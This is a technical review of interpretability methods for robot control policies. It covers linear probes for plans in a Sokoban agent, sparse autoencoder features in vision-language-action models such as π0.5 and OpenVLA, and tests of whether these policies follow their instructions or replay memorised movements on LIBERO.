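*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete probing study of an acting agent. It examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is a recurrent convolutional network trained on 250 million moves. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each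 move. It has no built-in simulator of the game, yet earlier work had found that such agents solve more levels when they get extra time before moving.

Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". The correct labels depend on the rest of the episode, so a probe cannot copy them from the board. Each probe had 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers at one square. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, scoring them with macro F1 because most squares are labeled "never".

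These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to a probe's input greatly improved results on the raw board but hardly improved them on activations, so the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

The decoded labels, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the paper's examples, several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and a longer route replaced a short one that was blocked. When the team forced the agent to stand still for five steps, the decoded labels matched its later moves more closely with each internal update.

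All of this could still have been a by-product with no influence on the moves. To find out, the team built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the activation $g$ at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for label $k$. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so an edit that only disrupted its behavior would fail. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

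| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path: trained probe | Untrained probe | Agent pushes a box the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes, tested on 200 levels (25 designs in eight orientations). Results from the untrained vectors varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path, so a single random vector would have been a poor control. In the paper's examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route after the edit. The researchers had marked a direction only at the start of that route, so the agent itself must have computed the remaining directions.

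Across checkpoints from the first 50 million moves of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plan well. A robot arm is harder to study this way because a VLA has no comparable grid of future movements. Sokoban has a natural list of squares and directions to probe for, and the agent's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square.

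### Readable but unused

The Sokoban agent acted on the information that probes found in it, but robot policies sometimes don't. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took ten LIBERO-Object scenes and changed only which of six visible objects the instruction named. Linear probes on the instruction positions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the named object almost without error. But when the instruction named a new object, π0.5 went for it in 13.0 per cent of trials and for the scene's original target in 86.5 per cent. For GR00T N1.7 the figures were 1.3 and 96.5 per cent. Grant and colleagues likewise identified the type of prompt with over 99 per cent accuracy in models whose behaviour barely depended on it.

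The probe reads the positions where the object's name enters the network, so even an untrained network would probably pass the same test. The result does rule out the explanation that the policy had erased the name by the layers tested. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in these activations depended on the named object alone and how much on the scene alone. After fine-tuning on robot data, the object's share fell and the scene's share rose in all 12 components they tracked, at every layer they analysed from the second onward. A probe can miss such a shift entirely, because it can read a weak signal perfectly if the signal is consistent.

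Physical properties show a similar gap. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) probed seven VLAs for twelve properties of household objects, including mass, fragility, material and price. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels from the objects' names, and Xu tested the probes on objects held out from training. Every property was readable above chance on average. At the words naming the object, probes for mass and fragility beat chance by 0.19, compared with 0.41 for the object's category. That comparison is uneven because the mass probe picks the heavier of two objects, so it can beat chance by at most 0.5, while a probe that chooses among many categories can beat chance by more. Price and sound are fairer comparisons because Xu also tested them on pairs of objects, and their probes beat chance by 0.30 and 0.31.

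After training on robot data, the policies' scores at these positions were lower than those of the vision-language models they were built from, by 0.08 for mass and 0.10 for fragility. At the image positions, however, the score for mass rose by 0.08.

Xu then made objects heavier in LIBERO and signalled the change to six of the policies. A milk carton's mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams and the instruction called it a "full carton of milk", while mugs and bowls were shown filled with coffee or soup. Most policies lifted the heavy object the same way as the light one. SmolVLA lifted more slowly for a "full" carton, but it did the same for an "empty" one, so it was responding to the wording. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted visibly filled containers faster, the opposite of what people do with heavy objects. These tests change the policies' inputs and not their activations, so they leave open whether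 the policies failed to represent the extra mass or represented it but didn't use it. Probing for mass during the same lifts would distinguish the two.

### Removing the direction

A monitor that only has to predict trouble, such as the one in *Progress Probes P²*, can rely on information that the policy ignores. An explanation of the robot's movement cannot, so researchers test it, usually by deleting the probed direction from the activation:

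$$h'=h-\hat w\,\hat w^\top(h-\mu)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average activation. If $\mu=0$, $h=(2,1)$ and $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$, the activation has a component of 2 along $\hat w$, and removing it leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$. After this removal, the old probe gives the same answer for every input. The network may store the property along other directions too, so researchers should then train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat the removal until no new probe succeeds.

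The policy then runs complete rollouts with the edit applied at every step, and comparison rollouts with random directions removed instead. If success falls only when the probed direction is removed, the policy probably depends on it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses a less selective version on vision-language models, replacing whole activations at the most readable patches with the dataset average. This removes all the information in those patches, so a drop in performance can't be traced to one property.

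Removing only the direction a probe finds can still change the behavior of a policy that doesn't use the probed property. Suppose an activation has two entries, $(p+q,\;q)$, where $p$ is the height of a mug and $q$ is the brightness of the room. The perfect probe for height subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. Removing that direction turns both entries into $q+p/2$. A policy that uses only the second entry, and so never used height, will now behave differently. Comparing the result with the removal of random directions doesn't expose this error. The change in behavior has to match the property, as in Sokoban, where the edits sent the agent along one particular route. If a policy does use the mug's height, removing it should cause errors in how high the gripper goes and change little else.

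The opposite error is also possible, because the best direction for reading a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. Jeong and colleagues moved OpenVLA-OFT's activations along several directions and measured the effect on the white mug's height after one chunk. The fixed probe's direction lowered the mug by 2.2 millimetres when it should have raised it, and the action-dependent probe's direction raised it by only 2.1 millimetres. They then traced the probe's prediction back through the policy's action head, the small network that turns activations into movements, to find the change in activation that would raise the mug most. Moving along that direction raised it by 12.9 millimetres, as much as a direction computed with the simulator. If they had tried only the first two directions, they might have concluded that the policy makes almost no use of the mug's height.

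## Sparse autoencoder features in robot policies

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it may reveal properties nobody thought to look for. Researchers then have to check that the SAE's dictionary preserves the information the robot needs, determine what each feature represents, and test whether the arm responds to it. The published studies made different choices at nearly every step, which explains much of their disagreement over whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn general skills or fragments of their demonstrations.

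### Recording activations and training the dictionary

Jin and colleagues recorded activations during 50 rollouts of each LIBERO task. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, instead ran the policy over existing recordings of 1,693 episodes from LIBERO and 2,000 from DROID, a large collection of real-robot episodes from many places. Using recordings takes less work because nobody has to run a robot or a simulator, but they contain few of the situations that arise when this policy fails. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to detect failures, so they trained on successful and failed rollouts.

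Most studies sample several layers, and in π0.5 they sample both the backbone and the action expert. An engineer should first check that a change at the chosen layer can affect the arm's movement. Swann and colleagues include the backbone's last layer in their π0.5 averages, although that layer's output never reaches the action expert.

π0.5 processes 768 image positions at each step, plus the text positions. Storing one layer's activations at every position would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for the DROID episodes alone, so Swann and colleagues averaged them into one vector per step. Jin and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues kept the positions separate.

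Dictionary sizes differ too. Swann and colleagues used 2,048 features for π0.5's backbone, equal to the number of entries in the activation, because many features in larger dictionaries never fired. Jin and colleagues used 32,768 for OpenVLA, but only about 3 per cent ever fired at layers 16 and 24. Ahmed and colleagues used four times as many features as the layer's width and, for OpenVLA, tuned the sparsity so that about 50 fired at each position.

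### Running the robot on reconstructed activations

Before naming any feature, an engineer should check how often the robot still succeeds on the SAE's reconstructions. The collapse at OpenVLA's layer 16 was one of twelve such tests by Jin and colleagues:

| Policy and stream | Layer | Variance captured | Success, original activations | Success, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
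| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 16 | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

Grant and colleagues confirmed the OpenVLA result independently: inserting an SAE cut success to zero at every layer except the last.

Both teams blame OpenVLA's discrete action bins. The model outputs seven tokens per step, or 700 in a 100-step rollout. If the reconstruction changes each token independently with a probability of 1 per cent, an average of seven tokens change per rollout, and the probability that none change is $0.99^{700}\approx 0.0009$.

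Many of those errors would be harmless, because a neighbouring bin differs by only 1/256 of the range and the policy can correct the movement after the next camera image. But when two distant bins have almost equal scores, a tiny disturbance can switch the output between them. The standstill typical of the failed rollouts explains a drop to zero better than the error count does, because an arm fails if it stalls even once.

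OpenVLA-OFT has continuous outputs, so it provides a partial test of the explanation based on bins. Grant and colleagues report that it can run on reconstructions as long as the SAE processes each position separately. This supports the explanation, but OpenVLA-OFT also produces its actions in parallel, so the bins aren't the only difference.

The figure of 99.9 per cent of variance explained at layer 16 may be inflated. When Ahmed and colleagues trained an SAE on OpenVLA's activations, they excluded two positions because their vectors are far longer than the rest. An SAE trained with such positions included can capture most of the variance by reconstructing those few vectors well. Their SAE at layer 20 left 19.5 per cent of the variance unexplained on one LIBERO suite, and 22.3 per cent from new starting states. Nobody has tested whether long vectors account for the layer 16 figure.

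When researchers edit a single feature, they can add the SAE's reconstruction error back, as Stevens and colleagues did with image models. This keeps the error from disrupting the robot's behavior, but it also hides whatever the SAE has missed. To measure what the SAE loses, Jin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an OpenVLA rollout would succeed. On LIBERO-Spatial, the balanced accuracy was 0.98 with the original activations and 0.79 with the SAE's features. On the other three suites, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10.

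### What averaging removes

Grant and colleagues tested averaging on π0.5 by averaging the 50 action positions into one vector, reconstructing it with an SAE and writing the result back to all 50 positions. Success fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent across the four LIBERO suites, even though the reconstruction captured over 95 per cent of the variance. Each action position represents a different moment in the coming movement. Averaging removes the differences between positions, which even a perfect SAE could not restore, so the expert can no longer distinguish approaching an object from grasping it or finishing the task.

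The effect of averaging across positions depends on the architecture and on how the reconstruction returns to the network. When the reconstruction replaces the activations, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT need separate positions, but SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, works either way. X-VLA and the action module of GR00T work with averaging if the reconstruction returns as a residual, meaning that the difference between the reconstruction and the average is added to the original activations. Suppose two positions hold the values 1 and 3, and the SAE reconstructs their average, 2, as 1.9. Replacement sets both positions to 1.9, while adding the difference of −0.1 gives 0.9 and 2.9, which keeps the positions distinct. Success with the residual method is weaker evidence for the dictionary, because the policy still has most of its original activations.

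Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs whose objective compares the features of neighbouring moments. The features became nearly identical from one moment to the next, with average similarity rising from 0.86 to 0.997, and performance dropped on every model.

### Naming features by inspection and statistics

To name features, Swann and colleagues picked a random episode, plotted its 50 to 100 most active features next to the camera images, and looked for bursts of activity that coincided with an event such as a grasp. They then searched the whole dataset for the episodes where the same feature was most active. One π0.5 feature fired when the gripper took hold of an object and again when it put the object down, so it fired twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another was active while the arm carried the object. The team could interpret 95 of 120 features sampled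 at random from π0.5 and OpenVLA.

A feature can be interpretable and still respond to only one kitchen or one recorded movement. The team called such features memorised, and called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event across many episodes. To sort whole dictionaries, they described each feature by four statistics:

- coverage $c$, the share of episodes in which the feature fires at all
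- onset count $\bar o$, how often it switches on in those episodes
- magnitude $\bar a$, its average peak value
- run length $\bar\ell$, the average length of an active stretch as a share of the episode

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a classifier, which for LIBERO came out as

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,\bar o+1.80\,c+0.52\,\bar a-0.36\,\bar\ell)$$

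Here $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. A grasping feature with a peak of 1 gets 0.86 if it is active in 99 per cent of episodes and switches on twice in each, for a tenth of the episode each time. A feature with the same peak gets 0.13 if it is active in 5 per cent of episodes and switches on once in each, for half the episode.

By this measure, 97 per cent of the features in π0.5's backbone were memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89 per cent after fine-tuning on DROID. For OpenVLA the figure was 99.6 per cent.

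The formula gives low scores to some features that most people would call general. A feature for "object lifted" that switches on exactly once in 99 per cent of episodes, with the same peak and a run length of 0.1, scores only 0.49. A feature for a wine bottle that appears in one task out of forty has almost no coverage, however reliably it detects the bottle. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can label general features as memorised when they are active in only a small part of the dataset. Its accuracy on the labelled features was 100 per cent for LIBERO and 97 per cent for DROID, but this is weak evidence of how it handles such cases, because the team had left out ambiguous features.

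Another problem with comparing the datasets is that each has its own formula. A feature that switches on once in half of all episodes, with a peak of 1 and a run length of 0.1, scores 0.28 under the LIBERO formula and 0.60 under the DROID one, so the same statistics count as memorised on LIBERO and general on DROID. Part of the difference between 97 and 89 per cent could therefore come from the change of formula, although more varied training data may well produce more general features.

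### Ranking features by events in the rollout

Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movement instead of the features. An algorithm reduces the gripper's path to the few points needed to redraw it with straight lines, usually four to seven per rollout. These points tend to mark moments such as a grasp or a release. The method groups points with similar camera images, robot state and progress through the task, and keeps the groups that occur in at least half of a task's rollouts. A vision-language model can describe each group in words, but the ranking doesn't use these descriptions.

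Every feature then gets a score for how well its activity around an event matches a brief pulse, a switch from off to on, or a switch from on to off:

$$s=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{\delta=-w}^{w}\tilde q(\delta)\,\bar z_{t+\delta}\Big)$$

Here $\bar z_{t+\delta}$ is the feature's activity $\delta$ steps from the event at time $t$, and $\tilde q$ is one of the three shapes, shifted to average zero and scaled to length 1. The study used a window of $w=5$ steps on each side. The score depends on how the feature's activity changes around the event, not on how active the feature is overall. With $w=2$, for example, a feature that stays at 5 scores 0, while one that goes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 1.10 against the off-to-on shape.

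To test the ranking, the team set one feature at a time to zero throughout each rollout. At layer 31 of OpenVLA, zeroing each of the five top-ranked features cut success from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent on average. Zeroing the features with the highest average activity lowered it only to about 64 per cent, and zeroing random features had no clear effect. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helped identify which features OpenVLA depends on.

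For π0.5, by contrast, removing one feature from the backbone lowered success by less than 3 percentage points on average, whichever ranking was used to select it. In the action expert, removing nearly any top-ranked feature brought success close to zero, including those selected for average activity alone, so using event timing to select features gave no advantage there.

Linking a feature to an event also doesn't establish what the feature does. Jin and colleagues took 30 groups of events from the long LIBERO tasks and suppressed the best-matching feature for each, once in the task the events came from and once in a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5's expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. Many of these features probably contribute to movements that all the tasks share. The ranking gives an engineer a short list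 of features to test, but the engineer still has to work out what each one does.

### A naming rule with a held-out test

The MIND method of Ahmed and colleagues fixes the list of possible names before anyone examines a feature. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped". Decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with them. If feature $i$ fires on the set of activations $F_i$, and concept $c$ is true on the set $X_c$, the rule calculates

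$$P_i=\frac{|F_i\cap X_c|}{|F_i|},\qquad R_i=\frac{|F_i\cap X_c|}{|X_c|}$$

Precision $P_i$ is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is true, and recall $R_i$ is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. A feature can be named after a concept if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and it has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. The procedure also tests four thresholds for what counts as firing and includes the chosen threshold in the name.

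The name must then pass again on episodes not used to choose it. The feature must reach the same levels there and fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of the firings coming from any one episode. These conditions exclude a feature that responds to one memorised recording.

Suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper is about to close on 184 of those occasions, out of 1,000 closures in all. The feature's precision is 0.92, which justifies labeling it "gripper about to close", but its recall is only about 0.18 because it misses 816 closures. When the feature doesn't fire, the policy may still be about to close the gripper, because another feature may represent that decision.

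High precision is also easy to reach for a concept that is nearly always true. On a physical robot, over 3,000 random directions in π0.5's action expert received names for concepts that hold at every action position. Ahmed and colleagues counted such concepts separately. For the other concepts, their controls support the names. On OpenVLA, neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy yielded no names. On π0.5 in simulation, the dictionaries yielded names for 42 to 53 concepts per task, against 13 to 16 for single entries of the activation and 8 to 11 for random directions.

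The named features are also fairly stable. Two OpenVLA dictionaries trained from different random starts shared 81 to 83 per cent of them. But when Jin and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features across training runs, at most two matched.

In the action expert, features named for decisions are harder to interpret because their meaning may depend on the denoising step. By the last step, the expert's input is close to the finished movement, and on the physical robot 57 to 59 per cent of the variance in its activations reflected the action. A feature named "closing next" may therefore only repeat the expert's input. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, no dictionary features could be matched to concepts, while single entries of the activation could be matched to four concepts on each task.

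### Clamping a named feature

Clamping fixes a feature at a high value while the robot runs. On OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues clamped each named feature at 1.5 times the highest value it had reached in training, then ran a task that had not been used to train the dictionary or name the features. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random vectors of equal size never raised it by more than 0.08. The two exceptions were downward movements. Clamping one feature had only a partial effect on these, but clamping all the features with the same name together raised the share to 1.00.

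On π0.5, clamping the feature labelled as movement along $+x$ lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06 when it should have raised it. Clamping random features raised the share to 0.48. Directions from supervised probes also pointed the wrong way, so the SAE wasn't the cause. Jeong and colleagues had a similar result with a probe on OpenVLA-OFT, where the best direction for reading a mug's height had the opposite of the intended effect and lowered the mug. Ahmed and colleagues did find a feature that pushed the arm along $+x$ on every step, but clamping it cut task success from 100 per cent to zero. The feature was also labelled as movement along $-x$, with a precision of at most 0.37, which is far too low to justify the label.

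Ahmed and colleagues read the reversal as confirmation that π0.5 acts through the named quantity. The effect is along the right axis but in the opposite direction, so an engineer who relied on the name to move the arm away from a person would move it closer. The team also clamped only features for decisions, so a name such as "bowl grasped" has passed a test of prediction, but there is no evidence yet that the policy uses the feature.

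Swann and colleagues steered two features of π0.5's backbone by adding their directions at every position. One, normally active just before a grasp, made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. The other, a carrying feature, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one case it pushed the basket aside. Each test covered three simulated tasks. The team reports that many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects. Grant and colleagues report that the team also steered the choice of object on a real robot.

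None of this shows that a policy is especially sensitive to the directions an SAE finds. Jin and colleagues compared these with other directions, using disturbances of the same size. In π0.5's action expert, partly suppressing the top-ranked SAE feature reduced success from 99 to 77 per cent. A direction from principal component analysis, a standard method that needs no SAE, reduced it to 79.5 per cent, and a random direction chosen by the same ranking reduced it to 89 per cent. Given the uncertainty in these figures, the SAE feature's effect is hard to distinguish from the principal component's. In OpenVLA, no direction had a clear effect at that strength. Tests of single features therefore need size-matched comparisons with other directions.

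### Are most features memorised?

Swann and colleagues conclude that most features of a fine-tuned VLA correspond to memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this conclusion results from the method, because averaging hid the general features and nobody had tested the feature names on new episodes.

There is good reason to suspect the averaging, because it shrinks features that are active at only a few positions. If a bowl's feature has a value of 1 at 16 of 768 image positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is about 0.02, while a feature for the whole scene that is active everywhere keeps its full value. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenVLA keeps much of the robot's state at the last position of the instruction, and averaging that position with almost 800 others would nearly erase this information. An SAE trained on the averages will tend to learn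 features for whole scenes, and these look memorised when the dataset has only about twenty scenes.

The averaging result from Grant and colleagues is weaker support than it seems, because the 97 per cent figure comes from a different kind of experiment. Grant and colleagues saw the drop to 3.3 per cent when they averaged action positions in the expert and put the result back into the running policy. The 97 per cent figure comes from the backbone, where Swann and colleagues averaged mostly image positions and only read the result, without putting it back into the policy.

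The counts from MIND don't contradict the original finding either. In each suite, between 28 and 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features, or less than 0.4 per cent, had names for states or decisions that still held from new starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed 0.45 per cent of OpenVLA's features as general. The two figures measure different things, since a feature without a name in MIND may represent something general that was missing from the list. But they don't show that using separate positions makes a mostly memorised dictionary mostly general. MIND does establish that some features keep a precise meaning in new episodes, but Swann and colleagues had also found general features.

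Ahmed and colleagues have not isolated the effect of averaging either. In their experiments, they replaced the trained policy, the dictionary or parts of the failure monitor, but never compared averaged and separate positions with everything else fixed. Swann and colleagues tried a compromise, with one vector per camera and one per word, and found the features promising but generally less interpretable.

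*Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends the statistical approach to compare VLAs with world-action models, which also generate a representation of the future scene. It trains SAEs on activations for the current images, the imagined future and the action, then classifies the SAE features using the four statistics from Swann and colleagues and three others. It uses one classifier per dataset, so the same formula applies to every model. A gap between the two kinds of model could still reflect how often their features activate rather than how general their meaning is.

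Researchers could settle the dispute by training two dictionaries of the same size on the same layer and rollouts, one on averaged activations and one on activations at each position, then applying both the statistical classifier and MIND's rule to each. If averaging is the cause, the share of general features should be much higher in the position-by-position dictionary under both measures. The test episodes should include new scenes, because the tasks within LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object share a single base scene, and a feature's name that holds on a new task in those suites may still depend on that scene.

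Researchers could then test whether the supposedly memorised features store demonstrations by weakening the features tied to one recorded scene and running the policy in that scene and in others. As a control, they would repeat the test with other features that are equally active. If the original features hold fragments of the demonstration from that scene, weakening them should lower the policy's success rate mainly there.

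## Testing whether a policy follows its instruction or repeats a learned path

VLAs that pass more than 90 per cent of LIBERO's standard tests can still fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. A policy could pass these tests by finding the object named in the instruction or by repeating a movement it learned for that scene. The tests can't show which it did, because they reuse the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and goals, and shift the objects' starting positions only slightly (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, *LIBERO-PRO*, 2025). Researchers therefore change the scene, the instruction or the policy's activations, and record what the arm does.

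### Changing the scene

When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. π0.5 did best on LIBERO-Goal, where it succeeded 38 per cent of the time. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. Changing the instruction to "xxx" barely changed the arm's movement. The paper illustrates these three cases but doesn't report success rates for them.

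Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things separately. Some of their success rates, in per cent, were:

| Policy | Standard test | Robot's starting pose | Camera position | Object layout | Instruction wording | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 59.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 79.6 |

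The layout figures look mild next to LIBERO-PRO's because they combine two kinds of change. Adding distracting objects reduced the performance of π0 and four other models only a little, but moving the target object reduced it much more.

The drop when the arm starts from a different pose could also help distinguish between two kinds of memory. OpenVLA outputs changes in the gripper's position, so a policy that replayed a fixed series of changes from a start 5 centimetres to the left would finish 5 centimetres to the left. A policy that aimed for a remembered place on the table could correct for the new start, but would still miss an object that had moved. However, an unfamiliar view of the arm could also explain the drop.

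Newer policies do much better overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total of 84.6 per cent for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a total of 87.8 per cent, with 96.2 per cent for changed starting poses but only 58.4 per cent for changed layouts. This would fit a policy that aims for memorized positions. Six of the seven kinds of change leave every object where it was, so a policy can score a high total and still do poorly when the target moves.

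Part of the weakness may come from how a policy represents its actions. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses the policy's movements in a local coordinate frame that depends on the current observation, instead of one fixed to the world. The gains were largest when the camera or the robot's starting pose changed, and the success rate with changed layouts was 82.1 per cent.

### Changing the instruction

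Grant and colleagues ran five VLAs with an empty instruction. Each cell gives the success rate with the correct instruction, then with none:

| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | not reported |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 87.6% → 28.0% |
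| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | not reported | 83.0% → 67.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy that ignored the instruction and always did the same task would pass 10 per cent of the tests. Success rates without an instruction are near or below that level. π0.5 must use the instruction to reach 92.6 per cent, because the scene doesn't indicate which task to do. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, which can reveal the task. OpenVLA-OFT's 96 per cent there shows that it didn't need the instruction in those scenes, but doesn't show that it can't use one.

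Failure without an instruction is harder to interpret. The policy always received a sentence during fine-tuning, so it may fail on an empty one only because that input is unfamiliar. SmolVLA failed in all 12 trials with an empty, one-token or irrelevant instruction and succeeded in 11 of 12 with the real one. The figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA also come from one starting layout per task, so 500 episodes cover only ten layouts.

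A policy that knows ten sentences and ten movements can follow instructions by learning which sentence goes with which movement, without understanding the sentences. Several results for π0.5 are consistent with this. On LIBERO-Goal, giving it another task's instruction cut success on the original task from 91.5 per cent to zero, as one would expect if the sentence selects the movement. But when Grant and colleagues changed only the object's name, they detected no change in where the gripper ended up, in 220 LIBERO-Object episodes and 180 LIBERO-Goal episodes. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials. In Jiang and colleagues' test, it went for a newly named object only 13 per cent of the time.

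Fei and colleagues report that removing the instruction from OpenVLA-OFT significantly reduced success only on the long tasks, but Grant and colleagues found that it cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 98 to 12 per cent. The second result is more plausible, because the LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene and a policy cannot tell which goal is right without the instruction.

Grant and colleagues also revised their conclusion. In the abstract of an earlier version, based on three models and about 25,000 episodes, they reported that policies with empty instructions matched their normal success rates. In the current version, based on more than 420,000 episodes, they report large drops in success rates on most suites. Some later work still relies on the older claim. For example, Wulff and Cangelosi cite a March 2026 version as evidence that these policies are effectively vision-only.

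### Activation patching and its shortcut

Changing the instruction shows whether it affects behaviour, but not where in the network it acts. Activation patching can locate the effect by using two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a single word. Researchers save the activations from the clean input, run the corrupted input, and replace its activation at one layer with the clean one. Wulff and Cangelosi measure the effect at layer $\ell$ as a difference:

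$$\text{effect}(\ell)=\mathcal{M}_{\text{patched}}(\ell)-\mathcal{M}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a number computed from the output, in their case the flow-matching loss, which measures how far the predicted velocity is from the one in the demonstration. The first term is $\mathcal{M}$ after the replacement, and the second is $\mathcal{M}$ in the corrupted run.

Every layer and position needs its own forward pass, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

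$$\text{AP}(\ell)\approx(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})^\top\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M}$$

Here $a_\ell^{\text{clean}}$ and $a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$ are the layer's activations in the two runs. The gradient gives the rate at which $\mathcal{M}$ changes near the corrupted activation, and the formula assumes this rate holds all the way to the clean one. Suppose $\mathcal{M}$ stays at 0 until an activation passes 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. If the corrupted activation is 0 and the clean one is 3, patching changes $\mathcal{M}$ by 2, but attribution patching predicts no change because the gradient at 0 is zero.

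Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations of the ten long LIBERO tasks. They corrupted the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene
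- deleting the instruction

Reversed directions produced the largest attribution effects in the early layers of both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about as much effect as using a synonym. This would be expected if the policies rely on the scene whenever it identifies the task. If there are two plates on the table, the policy can determine which one to use only from the word "left" or "right".

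In GR00T N1.7, reversing the direction words had this effect but barely changed the overall geometry of the activations, so comparing representations alone would not have shown how much these words matter.

Across the layers that the team checked, attribution patching was a good shortcut for activation patching in GR00T N1.7, where the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946, but not in π0.5, where the correlation was 0.089. For reversed directions at four π0.5 layers, attribution patching predicted almost no effect, while activation patching found a strong one. An engineer should therefore check attribution patching against a sample of activation patching results before using it to rank the layers of a new policy.

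The paper's explanation of the negative values in the last layers also doesn't match its formula. Under the formula, a clean activation that helps the policy lowers the loss and gives a negative effect. The paper attributes the negative values to corruption that moved the output closer to the demonstration, but that would give a positive effect. This inconsistency affects only the signs of the effects, not their sizes.

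A larger limitation is the choice of $\mathcal{M}$, a loss that compares every output with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the policy correctly turns right, the loss therefore rises. The experiment shows that direction words influence the movement, but not that the policy interprets them correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi note that showing this would require closed-loop rollouts or new target movements.

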